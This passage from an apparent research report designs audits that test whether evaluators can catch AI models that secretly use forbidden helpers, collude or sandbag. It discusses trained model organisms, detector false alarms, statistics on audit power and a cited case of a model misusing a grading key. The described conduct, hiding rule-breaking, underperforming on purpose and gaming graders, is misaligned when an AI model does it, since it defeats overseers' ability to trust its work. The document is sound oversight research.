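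A simple rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the colluders' option separated successful collusion from honest committees almost perfectly after the vote, but found nothing before it. Similarly, auditors of hidden delegation shouldn't see the tested model's score, because an unusually good result could reveal that it is the model organism.

Mohsin and Rahman also trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, so the agents needed no instructions to collude. They compared these agents with the original model and with a version trained in the same way on honest replies. The results show that a detector can rank models well and still be a poor alarm. The best probe ranked the colluders above either control about 99% of the time. At the alarm threshold set in the earlier tests, it flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of the groups with honest training and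 28% of those with the original model. A second probe raised no false alarms but found only 14% of the colluding groups.

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured collusion both by having an AI judge read agents' messages and by calculating how much the agents' actions harmed the group's shared goal. Agents often planned to collude in their messages but then didn't act on the plan. An organism might likewise write that it will ask Model H for help and never do so. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether the auditors have to find the plan, the call to H or the use of H's answer.

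A test of hidden delegation could then work as follows:

1. Train the organisms on transcripts in which the prompt forbids helpers, one is reachable, and the model uses it without saying so. Vary the route, for example with a model interface, another run's files and a message board.
2. Train a second set of models in the same way on transcripts in which the model obeys the rule. Keep a third set untouched.
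3. Check from the gateway's log that the organisms use the helper much more often than the other models do.
4. Give unrelated, blinded auditors the same kinds of evidence they would have in a real audit, and ask for a verdict on every model.

If the auditors flag 15 of 20 organisms, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 89%. If they also flag 3 of 20 untouched models, the false-alarm rate is 15%, with an interval of about 5% to 36%. The evaluator must report both rates, because an auditor who flagged every model would find all 20 organisms.

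These rates show how much an audit of an ordinary model can reveal. Suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that the model delegates against the rules. If the auditors clear it, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 3%.

If the true detection rate is only 53%, the chance that the model broke the rules is still about 6%. If the auditors flag the model, the chance rises to about 36%, so they would need more evidence before concluding that it broke the rules.

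The intervals assume 20 independent organisms. If the 20 models come from five sets of training transcripts, four from each set, models from the same set may be similarly easy or hard to catch. With a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide only as much information as 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent organisms. Varying the training is therefore better than making more models with the same training.

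### Whether trained-in behaviour is easier to find

Critics of model organisms argue that fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples leaves unusual traces, so auditors may find a trained-in behaviour more easily than one that arose by itself. If so, a 75% detection rate on model organisms could greatly overstate how often auditors would find the same behaviour in ordinary models.

There is good evidence that the training method affects how easily auditors can find a hidden behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made 61 organisms with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read internal activity still found the quirk much more easily in some models than in others.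 Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real problems arise. They were usually much harder to find in models that had learned them from another organism's answers. But all these models were very small, at about a billion parameters.

Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) looked at 19 organisms from the same project and found that one tool revealed the quirk more easily in those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Crude training may therefore damage a model in ways that hide its quirk. They recommend checking an organism's general abilities and the naturalness of its output as well as its target behaviour.

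Taylor and colleagues see the same uncertainty in AISI's game. Their sandbagging models had learned to underperform without reasoning about it, so auditors could not find a plan to sandbag in the models' written reasoning. They might find one if a model had to work out when to sandbag. But a little training may bring out a password-locked model's full ability more readily than that of a model that sandbags in pursuit of its own goals.

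Using several training methods reduces the risk that one method's traces explain the result. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) did this with models from five families. The evaluator should report a detection rate for each method, because an average could hide a method on which the auditors nearly always fail.

The objection is probably weaker for tests of hidden delegation than for tests of internal-activity tools. If Model M calls a forbidden helper, the gateway records the same entry whether M learned to do so through fine-tuning or ordinary training. However, an organism's requests for help may be more predictable than an ordinary model's, which would make its transcripts easier to recognise.

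Researchers can also test auditors on behaviour that nobody trained into a model for the test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) put 90 questions whose true answers the researchers knew to Chinese models that avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers detected falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested the same lie detector on censored models like these and on models with trained-in hidden goals.

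To test whether auditors can find unpermitted help, evaluators could use transcripts of real cases, such as the *PostTrainBench* run in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max misused its grading key. Unpublished cases would be better, because an AI auditor may have read about published ones. But somebody has already caught every known case, so a test built from them may still be too easy.
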